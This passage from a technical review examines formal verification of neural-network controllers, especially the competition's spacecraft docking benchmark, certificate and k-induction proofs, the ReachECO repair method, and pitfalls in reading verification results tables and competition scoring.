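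JuliaReach refuted the airplane and double pendulum properties by starting from the corner where every coordinate has its highest value. That corner is a poor choice in the docking problem because the deputy starts at its farthest position, flying away from the chief and 0.11 m/s below the speed limit. The best starting state to try is probably (70, 70, −0.28, −0.28), where a forward thrust of about 0.06 N per axis would break the limit within a second.

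Testing this state and the other corners takes little computing time. JuliaReach refuted each of the other two properties in less than two seconds with a rigorous enclosure around a single run. Sasaki and colleagues do not say which starting states the developers simulated, so they may already have checked these corners. Finding a violation would solve the problem, with the answer "falsified".

### An easier problem with the same name

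Results for "2D Spacecraft Docking" in other papers may not be for the competition instance. Wang and colleagues tested POLAR-Express on a problem with this name. Its speed limit has the same form as in the competition, and the range they give, 0.2697 to 0.2755 m/s, matches the competition's formula. As in the competition, they check only the speed limit, not whether the deputy arrives.

In this initial set, both position coordinates are between 24 and 26 m, and both velocity components are exactly −0.1378 m/s. The starting positions therefore cover 4 m² instead of the competition's 1,296 m². The deputy starts at 0.195 m/s, which leaves a margin of at least 0.075 m/s, ten times the competition's smallest margin.

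The horizon is 120 control steps, three times as long as in the competition. A proof for this instance would show that a tool can follow a docking controller over many steps from a small initial set. It would be only weak evidence that the tool could solve the competition instance, where the main difficulties are probably the wide range of velocities and the thin margin.

Results from immrax, or from the method of Jafarpour and colleagues that it partly builds on, would need a similar caveat because both assume continuous feedback.

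### Experiments that would separate the causes

JuliaReach's smaller set differs from the competition instance in two ways at once, because halving the velocities makes the set narrower and also increases the margin. Two further tests would change only one of these at a time:

| | Smallest margin 0.007 m/s | Smallest margin 0.205 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Velocity ranges 0.56 m/s wide | Competition instance: "unknown" | Full initial set with a speed limit 0.198 m/s higher: no result in the 2026 report |
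| Velocity ranges 0.28 m/s wide | One quarter of the full set, with each velocity component on one side of zero: no result in the 2026 report | JuliaReach's smaller set: verified |

The developers can run the test with the higher limit on the reachable sets they already have, because those sets do not depend on the limit. If JuliaReach then succeeds, the thin margin was the main obstacle; otherwise, its over-approximation is too wide for other reasons. CORA would probably still fail, given how much its set grows.

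For the other test, the developers would split the initial set into four pieces by dividing each velocity component's range at zero. Each piece has the same dimensions as JuliaReach's smaller set but contains starting states with a margin of only 0.007 m/s. At about 7 s per piece, the test would take about half a minute. If JuliaReach verified all four pieces, it would also have solved the competition instance.

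A failure on these pieces would be harder to interpret, because the network might respond more sharply to fast states than to slow ones. The developers could then check the same four pieces against the higher limit. Success would suggest that the margin caused the first failure, while another failure would suggest that the network's response did.

Sasaki and colleagues do not mention splitting the initial set for docking, although JuliaReach's developers did so in four other problems, using 240 boxes in one of them. If each box took 7 s, 240 boxes for docking would take 28 minutes, twice as long as JuliaReach spent on the double pendulum.

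Measuring when the over-approximation first crosses the speed limit in existing runs would also help. A crossing in the first second or two would suggest that the thin margin is the cause, while a crossing after many steps would suggest accumulated error.

Developers can also check the range of thrust that the tool computes at the first sample. The tool knows the initial set exactly, so any excess width in that range comes from enclosing the network, not from earlier steps. Running the network on many starting states would show roughly how wide the true range is. If the two ranges nearly agree, the trouble starts later in the loop. If the computed range is much wider, the developers should first look for a tighter enclosure of the network.

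## Does a different proof or a different controller make docking verifiable?

The competition supplies the docking controller, and its tools prove properties by following sets of states forward in time. Researchers have verified versions of the docking problem by changing the controller, the proof method, or both. Mandal and colleagues changed both in 2024, but their proof covers only starting points close to the chief. In 2026, Kresse and colleagues kept the proof method but replaced the controller, and proved more than the competition asks for, from a larger initial set.

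### How a certificate works

A certificate is a function V that assigns a number to every state. If V has the right properties, checking a single control step is enough to prove what happens over all steps. The certificates of Mandal and colleagues combine two older ideas from control theory. A Lyapunov function decreases along every trajectory until the system settles, which proves that the system reaches its goal. A barrier function proves safety by separating safe states from unsafe ones.

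Let x⁺ be the state that follows x under the controller. For some numbers α > β and ε > 0, V must satisfy three conditions:

- V(x) ≤ β for every initial state x.
- V(x) ≥ α for every unsafe state x.
- V(x⁺) ≤ V(x) − ε for every state x outside the goal with V(x) ≤ β.

A trajectory starts at a value of at most β, and every step lowers the value by at least ε until the trajectory reaches the goal. The value therefore never rises to α, so the trajectory never enters an unsafe state. V must also have a lower bound, so the value can't keep falling by ε forever, and the trajectory must eventually reach the goal.

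The one-variable system whose state halves at every step is a simple example. Suppose that it starts between −1 and 1, that the goal is to come within 0.1 of zero, and that states beyond ±2 are unsafe. Then V(x) = |x| is a certificate with β = 1, α = 2 and ε = 0.05, because halving a number larger than 0.1 lowers it by more than 0.05. The conditions guarantee arrival within 18 steps. (The system actually needs four.)

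A certificate proof checks only one step ahead, so errors cannot build up. But someone has to find the certificate V first, and the third condition must hold for every state with V(x) ≤ β, including states the system never reaches.

The guarantee of arrival can also be very weak. Mandal and colleagues used β = 1 and ε = 0.0000001, and gave goal states the value −10. If V never falls below −10, the conditions guarantee arrival within 110 million steps, about three and a half years at one step per second. In simulations, most of their controllers docked in 50 to 60 steps.

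### Training, checking and adding counterexamples

For docking, nobody knows a formula for V, so Mandal and colleagues trained a second neural network to serve as the certificate. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Train a controller with ordinary reinforcement learning.
2. Train the certificate and the controller together on sample states. The training penalises each sample by the amount it violates a condition, plus a small margin.
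3. When no sample violates a condition any more, use the verifier Marabou to search all states for a violation.
4. If Marabou finds a violation, add several states near it to the samples and return to step 2. Otherwise, the certificate is proved.

The third step is necessary because training uses only the samples. Adding several nearby states makes the networks less likely to learn to satisfy the condition at one point while still violating it next to that point. The loop is not guaranteed to end, so Mandal and colleagues stopped each attempt after 12 hours.

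Marabou's running time grows quickly with the number of neurons, so both networks had to be small. The controller had two hidden layers of 20 ReLU neurons each, and the certificate had two of 30. To check the third condition, Marabou needs one copy of the controller and two copies of the certificate, one for each state. These contain 160 hidden neurons in total, compared with the 2,000 needed to follow the controller directly through 50 steps.

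Before settling on these sizes, Mandal and colleagues trained seven controllers with ordinary reinforcement learning and simulated each one 4,000 times, starting at rest up to 10 m from the chief on each axis. All but the smallest docked in at least 99% of runs, but the controllers obeyed the speed limit much less reliably. One with two layers of 32 neurons obeyed it in only 5% of runs, one with two layers of 64 in all runs, and one with two layers of 200 in 92%.

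### Filters and chains of certificates

Mandal and colleagues tried the basic method five times on each of five starting regions, which were squares around the chief ranging from ±1 m to ±5 m on each axis. Only one of the 25 attempts succeeded, on the smallest square.

They got further with a technique they call filtering. It is easy to test whether a state is unsafe or in the goal, so a small program does this before it calls the certificate network. The program returns 1.2 for every unsafe state and −10 for every goal state. Since α is just above 1, the second condition holds without any training. The fixed value for the goal also makes the third condition easier to learn, because an untrained network might give goal states a high value, so that a step into the goal would raise the value when it should lower it.

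With filtering, the procedure succeeded for squares up to ±3 m. At ±2 m all five attempts worked and took two hours on average. At ±4 m and ±5 m every attempt ran out of time.

To cover larger regions, Mandal and colleagues built chains of controllers, each with its own certificate. The first controller takes the deputy from a small region to the chief. The second starts further out and only has to bring the deputy to a state from which the first certificate guarantees arrival. A simple rule switches from one controller to the next. With five stages, they proved docking from a square of ±11 m in a little over 5.7 hours, and nearly all the training runs succeeded.

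This proof covers arrival, which the competition leaves out, and it has no time limit. But it only covers the state at the sampling times, so the deputy could still briefly exceed the speed limit between them. It also applies only closer to the chief. The corners of the ±11 m square are 15.6 m from the chief, while the nearest starting point in the competition is 99 m away. A deputy starting in the competition's initial set would first need another controller to bring it into the certified region.

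### Proof by k-induction

In a companion study from the same year, Mandal and colleagues proved arrival by k-induction, which considers k successive control steps from an arbitrary state instead of following the system from its initial set. To prove safety, it is enough to show that the first k states are safe and that k safe states in a row are always followed by another safe state. For arrival, a tool can check whether the deputy always gets closer to the chief within k steps. The companion study presumably uses this kind of argument, since its property is stated in terms of the Manhattan distance |s_x| + |s_y|.

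Docking controllers often fly in spirals, and for such irregular paths it is hard to find a property that holds from every state. Mandal and colleagues therefore changed the task and the controller to make a proof easier, an approach they call design for verification:

| | Original docking task | Version designed for verification |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers | 2 × 256, tanh | 2 × 20, ReLU |
| Starting distance | Up to 150 m | Up to 5 m |
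| Docking distance in training | 0.5 m | 0.25 m |
| Network inputs | Position, velocity, speed and speed limit | Position and velocity |
| Distance used in the reward | Straight-line | Manhattan |

The smaller network keeps Marabou's running time reasonable. Removing the speed and the speed limit from the inputs makes the controller less likely to learn irregular paths in response to them. The new reward uses the same distance as the proof. It is the sum of two terms, one that doubles whenever the distance falls by 5 m and one that doubles whenever it falls by 0.5 m, so it encourages the controller to approach both from far away and over the last metre.

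The most drastic change is to the starting distance, which shrinks the starting area by a factor of 900. K-induction then proved that the deputy arrives, and the certificates proved that it obeys the speed limit. Mandal and colleagues also tried three methods based on reachable sets, one working forwards from the start, one backwards from the goal and one on a simplified version of the state space, but all three failed on this benchmark. In 2024, they described returning to larger starting distances as ongoing research.

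Later work seeks certificates for much larger networks. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (Wang, Seiler and colleagues, 2026) considers a linear plant, as in docking, and derives conditions under which any two trajectories approach each other. The size of such conditions usually grows with the total number of neurons, but here it depends only on the widths of the last two layers. For the competition's docking network, the conditions would cover 258 of the 514 tanh neurons.

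But their condition cannot hold for the docking spacecraft as it stands. It allows each neuron's response to have any slope from 0 to 1, and a neuron with slope 0 doesn't react to the state. The trajectories would therefore have to approach each other even without control, which those of two drifting spacecraft with different velocities don't do. An engineer could first add a conventional controller that stabilises the deputy, but that would again change the system to suit the proof.

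### ReachECO: controllers made of logic circuits

Kresse and colleagues went back to propagating sets but chose a type of controller that a tool can evaluate exactly, called a differentiable weightless controller. Developers train it with gradients like an ordinary network, but the finished controller is a Boolean circuit. For docking, it compares each of the four state variables with 161 thresholds and passes the binary results through two layers of 1,024 lookup tables. Each table has six binary inputs and stores one output bit for each of the 64 input combinations.

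The thresholds divide the state space into cells, and the thrust is constant within each one. With 162 intervals per variable, there are about 689 million cells. Each cell is about 0.006 m/s wide in velocity.

This removes what is probably the main difficulty with the supplied controller, which is enclosing the output of a curved network over a wide set of states. The tool divides the set of states along the cell boundaries and evaluates the circuit once for each cell, which gives the exact thrust. Because the docking plant is linear, the tool can compute the next states accurately. The remaining error comes from storing the sets as boxes. No box can be wider than a cell, so an error in one step cannot make the commands in the next step much more uncertain. However, the boxes can still spread into cells that the deputy never visits.

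If a proof fails, ReachECO uses the failure to repair the controller. The name refers to engineering change orders, small corrections that chip designers make to a finished circuit. For docking, the procedure works roughly as follows:

1. Propagate the boxes forward by one control step and check that the speed limit holds throughout that second.
2. If a box might exceed the limit, look for a different thrust in its cell that keeps the deputy safe.
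3. If there is none, go back one step and look for a change there that leaves a safe way forward. Keep going back until a change works.
4. Combine all the changes so that each cell has exactly one thrust, as close to the original as possible, and continue the propagation with the new controller.

ReachECO has to go back because the mistake may lie several steps before the violation. A car that is too close to an obstacle and moving too fast can no longer avoid it, so the repair has to make it brake earlier. If ReachECO gets back to the initial set without finding a solution, it returns "unknown".

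Kresse and colleagues prove that the procedure is sound and always ends. They also prove that it finds a repair whenever one exists, provided that the repair uses commands that the search tries, its safety can be proved with the tool's own over-approximations, and the program that combines the changes does not run out of time. For docking, the search tried only one alternative thrust in each situation, taken from a simple backup controller that flies towards the chief at 0.15 m/s.

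### The docking proofs

The initial set in this experiment has the same velocities as the competition's, but both position coordinates range from 70 to 120 m instead of 70 to 106 m, so it contains the competition set and covers almost twice the area. The deputy must obey the same speed limit, including between samples, until it is within 0.35 m of the chief on each axis. This took more than 850 control steps, compared with 40 in the competition.

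Kresse and colleagues trained three controllers that differed only in their random starting values, and obtained a proof for all three:

| Controller | Simulated runs from the initial set that were safe before repair | Cells changed | Time for repair and verification | Lookup tables added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 5 | 15 minutes | 50 |
| 2 | 100% | 0 | 23 minutes | 0 |
| 3 | 75.9% | 3,309 | 65 minutes | About 6,400 |

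The second controller is the most informative. ReachECO proved it safe without changing any cells, so the type of controller was enough to make a proof possible. In a separate test, however, the controller broke the limit in 4.4% of 1,000 runs that started on a circle 130 m from the chief, though it never did so in runs from the initial set.

The first controller never broke the limit in simulation, yet ReachECO had to change five cells. Either these cells cause violations too rare for the simulations to find, or the over-approximation was too loose to prove them safe. The third controller was clearly unsafe, and most of its repairs are close to the chief. The competition's deputy cannot get that close in 40 seconds, so most of these faults would not have mattered in the competition's version.

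Even the largest repair affected fewer than one cell in 200,000. Kresse and colleagues compared their repairs with a simpler approach that changes every cell from which the deputy could exceed the limit in one step, whether or not the deputy ever reaches that cell. The simpler approach would have needed about 87,000 to 120,000 extra lookup tables per controller.

These results also suggest that the main obstacle to verifying the supplied controller is its network's response and the difficulty of enclosing it. The initial set has the same thin starting margin and wide range of velocities as the competition's, but neither prevented a proof for these controllers.

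Kresse and colleagues list the supplied controller as not verified. It stayed within the limit in all their simulated runs from the initial set, but broke it in 4.8% of the runs from the 130 m circle. No proof can therefore cover every starting point on that circle, at least if the runs continue until the deputy docks.

### Repair or retraining

An engineer could also respond to a failed proof by retraining the controller. Kresse and colleagues compared the two options on a simplified cruise control problem, in which five of their circuit controllers caused collisions in 12% to 33% of simulated runs. After ReachECO repaired the controllers, there were no collisions, and the proof holds for all future time.

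A conventional ReLU network was retrained for the same problem with a reward for keeping its distance. In five attempts, it never became completely safe, even in simulation, and in some attempts its performance collapsed. Retraining the circuit controllers on states where verification had failed did lead to proofs, but it changed the command in 97% of all states, compared with 8% for ReachECO, and took 25 seconds instead of 2. For this comparison, both methods were given in advance the states from which a collision is unavoidable. Without that information, a ReachECO repair took 19 seconds.

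This information matters because the search takes a lot of computation when the repair has to go back many steps. In docking, ReachECO had to go back an extra step only 21 times, because braking takes effect quickly relative to the speed limit.

### Training a network to be easier to verify

Developers can also keep an ordinary neural network and change how they train it. The competition's navigation task tests this idea by pairing a standard controller with a "robust" one, whose developers trained it on whole sets of states. Sasaki and colleagues report these results for 2026:

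| Tool | Standard controller | Robust controller |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | Verified in 412 s, with recursive splitting | Verified in 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | Verified in 135 s, with 640 pieces | Verified in 22 s, with 25 pieces |
| JuliaReach | Not verified | Verified in 7.6 s |
| immrax | No result | Verified in 33 s, with 225 pieces and continuous feedback |

All four tools verified the robust controller, but only two verified the standard one. The tools represent sets in quite different ways, so the robust controller's advantage does not depend on one particular method, although its size varies with the method. CORA was about 180 times faster on the robust controller than on the standard one, while CROWN-Reach was only six times faster.

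The evidence comes from only one pair of networks. The two controllers also steer the robot along different paths, and one path may be easier to analyse. Testing several controllers of each kind would show how much of the difference comes from training.

Robust training does not guarantee that a controller obeys the rule either. The competition's double pendulum also has a "more robust" controller, and CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all found that it violates its specification. (That specification is stricter than the one for the other pendulum controller, so the two results don't show which controller is better.)

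The competition has no such pair for docking. Adding a docking network with the same 512 tanh neurons but trained on sets would show whether the tools fail on networks of this size and type in general or only on this one.

### Does proving a different controller count?

None of these proofs solves the competition's docking problem, which concerns one particular network. The organisers fix the network so that differences in the results come from the tools. If participants could replace it, they could choose a controller that makes the proof trivial, such as one that just stops the deputy. The proof would then not show how well a tool handles neural networks.

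An engineer building a spacecraft can use any controller that docks safely, so they can replace the supplied network with one that comes with a proof. The linear controller in Chan and Mitra's rendezvous problem is one such option.

This defence works only if the new controller can still perform the task. Kresse and colleagues make a good case that theirs can. Their controllers have to dock, so they cannot pass by standing still. After repair, they earn average rewards of 2.99 to 3.07 in the original docking environment, compared with 3.10 for the supplied network. The differences are about as large as the usual variation between runs of a single controller.

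The two 2024 studies are less convincing in this respect because they made the task easier as well as making the controller easier to verify. A controller that docks from 5 or 11 m away cannot replace one that has to start at 150 m. The studies' lasting contribution is probably the method, since certificates prove that the spacecraft arrives, with no limit on the number of steps.

Sometimes the controller is fixed. A regulator may have to assess a system that a manufacturer has already built, or a team may be reluctant to replace a network it has tested for years. A tool that only works with specially designed controllers is of little help in these cases.

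Rounding the inputs of the existing network might be a reasonable compromise. Bak and Tran did this for ACAS Xu, and ReachECO's method applies to any controller that is constant within each cell. With the grid from the docking experiment, the supplied network would have to run once for each of 689 million cells. At about 67,000 multiplications per run, a modern graphics processor could probably finish within minutes. The result would be a proof, or a repair, for a controller that behaves almost exactly like the supplied one. Kresse and colleagues do not report trying this. An engineer could fly the rounded controller, but verifying it would not solve the competition problem, because it differs slightly from the supplied one.

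## How should the published results be read?

A results table lists only a problem name, a verdict and a running time for each attempt. Two teams that list the same problem may have analysed different versions of the system or different initial sets, and their running times depend on choices that the table leaves out. A few entries also contradict the text around them.

### One name, several systems

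The single pendulum is the clearest example in the 2026 competition of results that disagree without any being wrong. Three tools verified it and immrax falsified it. Immrax assumes continuous feedback, while the other tools hold each command for 0.05 s, so a command is 0.025 s old on average. This small delay matters because the initial set ends close to the starting angles at which the controller begins to fail, as a violation found in 2022 with slightly larger angles showed.

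Sasaki and colleagues credit immrax with proofs for cruise control, two controllers of the TORA problem (a cart on a spring, steadied by a rotating weight) and the robust navigation controller. These proofs all assume continuous feedback, so none covers the sampled controller that the competition defines. immrax's 0.12 s for cruise control is therefore not directly comparable with CORA's 3.2 s.

Replacing the plant with a discrete-time version can also change whether a specification holds. Akinwande and colleagues used the forward Euler method and found that four specifications fail: those for the airplane, the single pendulum and the two TORA controllers that have to reach a goal region. In continuous time, the airplane specification also fails, but competition tools have proved the other three.

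A rough calculation for the pendulum shows that a small error from the Euler method can decide whether the rule is met. This calculation and the TORA ones below follow from the published definitions. Suppose that the pendulum starts at 1.175 radians, moving outwards at 0.2 radians per second, and that a constant acceleration of 2.2 radians per second squared brings it back to exactly 1 radian after 0.5 s, when the rule begins to apply. The Euler method moves the pendulum through each step at the velocity it had at the start of the step, so the simulated pendulum responds slightly late. After 0.5 s it is at 1.0275 radians, which breaks the rule.

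For TORA, the effect is much larger. Without the rotating weight, the cart's position and velocity would trace a circle around zero. Each Euler step follows the tangent instead and ends on a larger circle. With a step of 0.5 s, the radius grows by a factor of √1.25 ≈ 1.118 per step and triples in ten steps:

| From the centre of the initial set, without the weight | Position after 5 s | Velocity after 5 s |
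|---|---|---|
| Exact motion | 0.21 | −0.85 |
| Euler version | 1.51 | −2.21 |
| Goal region | −0.1 to 0.2 | −0.9 to −0.6 |

The exact motion ends just outside the goal region, so the controller only has to correct it slightly. In the Euler version, the cart ends 1.86 away from the goal region. The weight can accelerate the cart by at most 0.1, which shifts the final state by less than 0.9 over the ten steps. The cart also misses the goal at every earlier step. The two failures are therefore not evidence against the networks, because no controller could reach the goal in this version.

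VerticalCAS, the aircraft problem, is ambiguous in a different way, because the result depends on how the pilot chooses the acceleration. For an initial climb rate of −22.5, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved safety if the pilot always picks the middle acceleration, but found a near collision if the pilot always picks the worst one. JuliaReach's developers analysed only the middle rule, so their table lists this climb rate as "verified". The near collision refutes the original specification, which allows the pilot either choice.

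### How much of the initial set a verdict covers

CORA's results table has a tick for CartPole with an asterisk next to the name. Only a later paragraph explains that the proof is for the smaller initial set, with each of the four sides cut to 40%. It therefore covers

0.4⁴ = 0.0256

or about 2.6% of the volume. These are probably also the easiest starting states. The initial set is centred on zero, and the controller has to bring the cart and pole to within 0.001 of zero, so the proof covers the states that are already closest to the goal.

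Covering the whole set with boxes of this size would take three along each of the four dimensions, or 81 in total. At CORA's 227 s per box, verifying them all would take about five hours. This assumes that the outer boxes are no harder to verify than the central one, which may be false.

JuliaReach's partial result for the quadrotor covers far less. It shrinks six sides of the set a hundredfold, which leaves 0.01⁶ of the volume, or one part in a trillion. Verifying the rest in boxes of the same size would take over 300,000 years at 10 s per box. CORA verified the whole set, and CROWN-Reach did so by splitting it into 1,024 pieces.

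The teams also record partial results differently. CORA's 2.6% of CartPole counts as verified, while JuliaReach's developers enter "unknown" for both the quadrotor and docking, although they proved the docking property for a quarter of the initial set. A count of verified benchmarks therefore includes CORA's partial result but omits JuliaReach's larger one.

Measuring by volume can also make a reduction look larger than it is when there are many variables. Shortening every side by 10% leaves 66% of the volume in four dimensions but only 53% in six. It is best to look at the side lengths as well.

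### What the running times leave out

The published time covers only the run that worked, not the days or weeks a developer may have spent finding the right settings. CORA's developers say they fine-tuned its parameters for every problem to balance precision and speed. JuliaReach's error tolerance ranges from 10⁻⁹ for the pendulums to 0.5 for docking, and its developers divided the single pendulum's initial set into twelve boxes of unequal size. CROWN-Reach's settings include 225 pieces for one of the double pendulum controllers.

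How the tools process these pieces can decide which tool looks fastest. On the TORA controller that has to stay within a range, CROWN-Reach took 2.9 s, CORA 9 s and JuliaReach 66 s. But JuliaReach analysed its 240 boxes one after another, at about 0.27 s each. Sasaki and colleagues note that the boxes are independent and could be analysed in parallel. With one box on each of the server's 64 cores, the analysis would need four rounds and might finish in just over a second, which would make JuliaReach the fastest of the three without any change to its algorithm.

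Hardware can favour a tool as well. CROWN-Reach and immrax are designed to run partly on graphics processors, but the published specification of the competition's server lists only an ordinary processor and memory. If the server has no graphics processor, neither tool could use one of its main advantages. In VNN-COMP, the competition for networks without a plant, teams instead choose among three rented machines of equal cost, two of which have a graphics processor (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Ten of the thirteen tools in the paper's results ran on one of those two.

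A tool's programming language can affect its start-up time as well as its running speed, because some tools have to compile parts of their code when they start. The AINNCS report does not say whether its times include this. JuliaReach's time for one VerticalCAS instance is 0.0003 s, which can hardly include starting the program. The VNN-COMP organisers measure each tool's start-up time on trivial networks and adjust the time limits accordingly. They also give no bonus for finishing a proof early.

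Year-to-year improvements in speed may have little to do with verification methods. JuliaReach's developers rewrote their libraries partly because updates to the Julia compiler had made the old code much slower, so some of the tool's gains in 2026 only recover lost speed.

The time needed to falsify a property depends heavily on where the search begins. JuliaReach refuted a double pendulum property in 0.4 s, but its developers chose the starting corner, and the 0.4 s does not include the time spent finding it.

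### The same tool in other hands

Developers usually get better results from their own tool than others do. The table compares results from the 2026 competition, where teams ran their own tools, with those of Akinwande and colleagues, who developed the competing tool CLIPPER:

| Tool | Problem | Run by its developers | Run by Akinwande and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN-Reach | Cruise control | Verified, 2.9 s | Inconclusive |
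| CROWN-Reach | Attitude control | Verified, 3.2 s | Verified, 2.4 s |
| CORA | Cruise control | Verified, 3.2 s | Verified, 60 s |
| CORA | Attitude control | Verified, 5.2 s | Inconclusive |
| CORA | Navigation, standard controller | Verified, 412 s | Verified, 265 s |
| immrax | Cruise control | Verified, 0.12 s | Verified, 10 s |
| immrax | Navigation, robust controller | Verified, 33 s | Inconclusive |

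The two columns differ in who ran the tool and in the setup, since the second uses discrete-time plants and a desktop computer. The other five tools in the study all proved the discrete-time cruise control property, so CROWN-Reach's failure there must come from the tool, perhaps from the changes Akinwande and colleagues made to its code.

The other gaps have specific causes too. CORA crashed partway through the discrete-time run when it used the settings from its developers' cruise control script, so Akinwande and colleagues had to use a less precise setting. For the robust navigation controller, immrax's developers used their newer polytope method, while Akinwande and colleagues used the interval method.

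Akinwande and colleagues checked every setting they used against the tools' own competition scripts and found that they had been running CORA with one general configuration, although its developers tune it for each problem. Correcting this made CORA's sets smaller but did not change any verdict. Most papers that compare a new tool with older ones would benefit from a similar check.

The summary also uses "solved" broadly. By this count, CLIPPER solves ten of twelve instances, but it proves the specification in only six of them. The other four have the false specifications, for which a tool gets credit if it computes a reachable set. CROWN-Reach proves the specification in only one of its four solved instances.

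### Contradictions in the record

The immrax result for attitude control is "falsified" in the table but verified in the text. In 2025, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues named attitude control as one of two problems where immrax's continuous feedback led to a different result, and the 2026 report repeats this. That seems to support the table.

The text is more credible than the table. immrax's developers show a run that breaks the rule for the pendulum, but none for attitude control. The problem's ambiguous definition could also explain the table. If a team reads the specification as "the system reaches the unsafe set", a cross means that the controller is safe. The reported difference between the tools may therefore be one of notation.

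A more serious contradiction concerns the remaining TORA controller, which must keep all four state variables between −2 and 2. Akinwande and colleagues list five tools as having proved this for the Euler version, with a step of 1 s. Let x₁ be the cart's starting position and x₂ its starting velocity, and let w₀ and w₁ be the accelerations from the weight in the first two steps. The cart's position after three steps is then

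2x₂ − 2x₁ + 2w₀ + w₁

In the initial set, x₁ is at least 0.6 and x₂ is at most −0.6, and the weight's accelerations are at most 0.1. The position is therefore at most −2.4 + 0.3 = −2.1, which is outside the permitted range for every starting state and every controller. The published definition and the five proofs cannot both be right. Most likely, the tools ran with a smaller time step than the one in the paper.

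Other slips are harmless but can confuse a reader. CROWN-Reach's table has no entry for CartPole but lists "unknown" for a problem called "Balancing", which is presumably the same one. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues call their 2024 report the eighth edition in the abstract and the sixth, which is correct, in the introduction.

### Wrong answers

A tool can use a sound method and still give wrong answers because of a bug in its code. Such errors are hard to notice when the tool reports a proof that no other tool can confirm or refute. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes such a case from VNN-COMP 2023. The verifier Marabou reported that it had proved every instance of a benchmark with image-recognition networks, and no participant found a counterexample to any of them. The proofs later turned out to be unsound because of a problem in how Marabou used an external solver.

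Mandal and colleagues also used Marabou to verify their docking certificates. Nothing suggests that this bug affected the certificates, but their proofs depend on the same kind of software being correct.

VNN-COMP discourages wrong answers through its scoring. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, "unknown" earns none, and a wrong answer costs 150. One mistake therefore cancels fifteen correct answers, and a claim is worth making only if it is right with a probability of more than

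150/160 ≈ 94%

When two tools give conflicting results, the one that reports a violation has to produce a valid counterexample. This rule is sensible because anyone can check a counterexample by running the network once. But a false proof earns full points unless another tool finds the counterexample.

Zhou and colleagues therefore built a benchmark with counterexamples they planted themselves. They trained each classification network on synthetic data to misclassify a few chosen inputs, but only by a small margin, since a large margin would make these inputs easier to find. They also trained it to classify other nearby inputs correctly, even when a program searched for errors among them. After training, they discarded every planted input that a stronger search could find.

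The counterexamples must be hidden because many verifiers begin with a quick search for them. If the search succeeds, the verifier never attempts a proof, so the test would not reveal a bug in the proof method. The benchmark has 26 networks with 206 hidden counterexamples, mixed with ordinary instances so that developers cannot assume that every property is false. It exposed bugs in Marabou, NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN, which CROWN-Reach extends.

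A version of the benchmark has since become part of the competition. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), every instance in that version has a counterexample, so any reported proof is probably the result of a bug in the verifier. A developer who knows this could hide such a bug by having the verifier return "unknown".

Rounding is a subtler source of error. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change the last digits of a sum. Earlier editions of VNN-COMP therefore accepted counterexamples that came within a small tolerance of violating a property. Suppose a network's output must stay below 1 and its true maximum is 0.99995. With a tolerance of 0.0001, one tool can correctly prove the property while another gets credit for submitting the input that gives 0.99995 as a counterexample.

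In 2026, the organisers closed this gap. A counterexample can now be used to penalise a tool that claims a proof only if it exactly satisfies the original conditions when a fixed reference program runs the network. If its output is off by no more than 0.0001, the tool that found it still gets full points. Ladner and colleagues admit that this is a compromise, because the reference program also rounds. The computer on a real spacecraft would round in its own way.

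AINNCS has no penalties and no hidden counterexamples. Its false properties are a weak test for bugs in the tools because simple simulations reveal the violations, and CORA and CROWN-Reach search for these violations before they attempt a proof. The organisers could make the test stronger by switching off this search and checking whether any tool then claims to have proved a false property.

For now, the main safeguard is agreement between tools, and its value depends on how much code they share. CROWN-Reach and CLIPPER both use the library auto_LiRPA to bound the network, so a bug in it could make both wrong. Agreement between CORA and JuliaReach is stronger evidence, because separate groups wrote them in different languages and they represent sets differently.

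### Old problems and tuned tools

The four tools that returned in 2026 reached almost the same verdicts as in 2025. Because the problems and the server were the same, any change in a tool's results must come from the tool or its settings. This is the main benefit of keeping the same problems. If the organisers replaced them each year, a higher success rate could mean either better tools or easier problems.

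The drawback is that developers have had years to tune their tools to these particular systems. Tuning doesn't make a proof less valid, but the results show what a tool can do when its own developers run it on a familiar problem. An engineer verifying the controller of a new drone has neither the developers' knowledge of the tool nor a familiar problem.

The effect of the tuning is hard to judge. CORA reached the same verdicts under a general configuration, which suggests that tuning matters less than one might fear, at least for that tool. But JuliaReach and CROWN-Reach rely on divisions of the initial set that differ from problem to problem, and their developers do not report results without these divisions.

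Only two of the benchmarks, docking and CartPole, also still lack a proof or a counterexample for the full initial set, if results with the simplified pilot rules count for VerticalCAS. A better tool would therefore have few chances to show that it is better, except by being faster.

In 2024 the organisers proposed a test on unseen problems. They could use new variants of the twelve problems for this test and keep the originals for tracking. This need not take much work, because the training code for the pendulum controllers is public and the organisers could use it to train new controllers for the same plants. If a tool verified the old controller but failed on several similar new ones, its settings would probably be too specialised.

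### A checklist for results tables

- **System:** Does the controller hold its command between samples? Is the plant continuous or discrete, and how long is the time step?
- **Initial set:** Does the verdict cover the whole set? If not, how long are the sides of the smaller set compared with the original?
- **Verdict:** Does "solved" mean a proof, a counterexample or only a computed set? Is the guarantee mathematical or statistical?
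- **Operator:** Did the tool's developers run it, or did a competing team? Did anyone change its code?
- **Time:** How many pieces did the tool analyse, and did they run in parallel? Who chose the settings, and on what hardware did the tool run?
- **Confirmation:** Has a tool with separate code reached the same verdict on the same system?
- **Consistency:** Do the table, the text and the problem's definition agree?

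## How does difficulty grow with the size of the system?

A closed-loop problem can be large because it has many state variables, a wide initial set, many control steps, a strongly nonlinear plant or a big network. The competition's problems differ in all of these at once, but comparing them still gives some idea of which factors matter. The table shows the 2026 results that Sasaki and colleagues report for seven problems. A time means that the tool proved the property.

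| Problem | State variables | Variables with a range at the start | Control steps | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | 2 | 2 | 20 | 4.1 s | 0.6 s | 4.1 s, 12 pieces |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | 4 | 4 | 20 | Unknown | 67 s, 225 pieces | 825 s, 72 pieces |
| CartPole | 4 | 4 | 500 | 227 s, smaller initial set | Unknown | No result |
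| Docking | 4 | 4 | 40 | Unknown | No result | Unknown |
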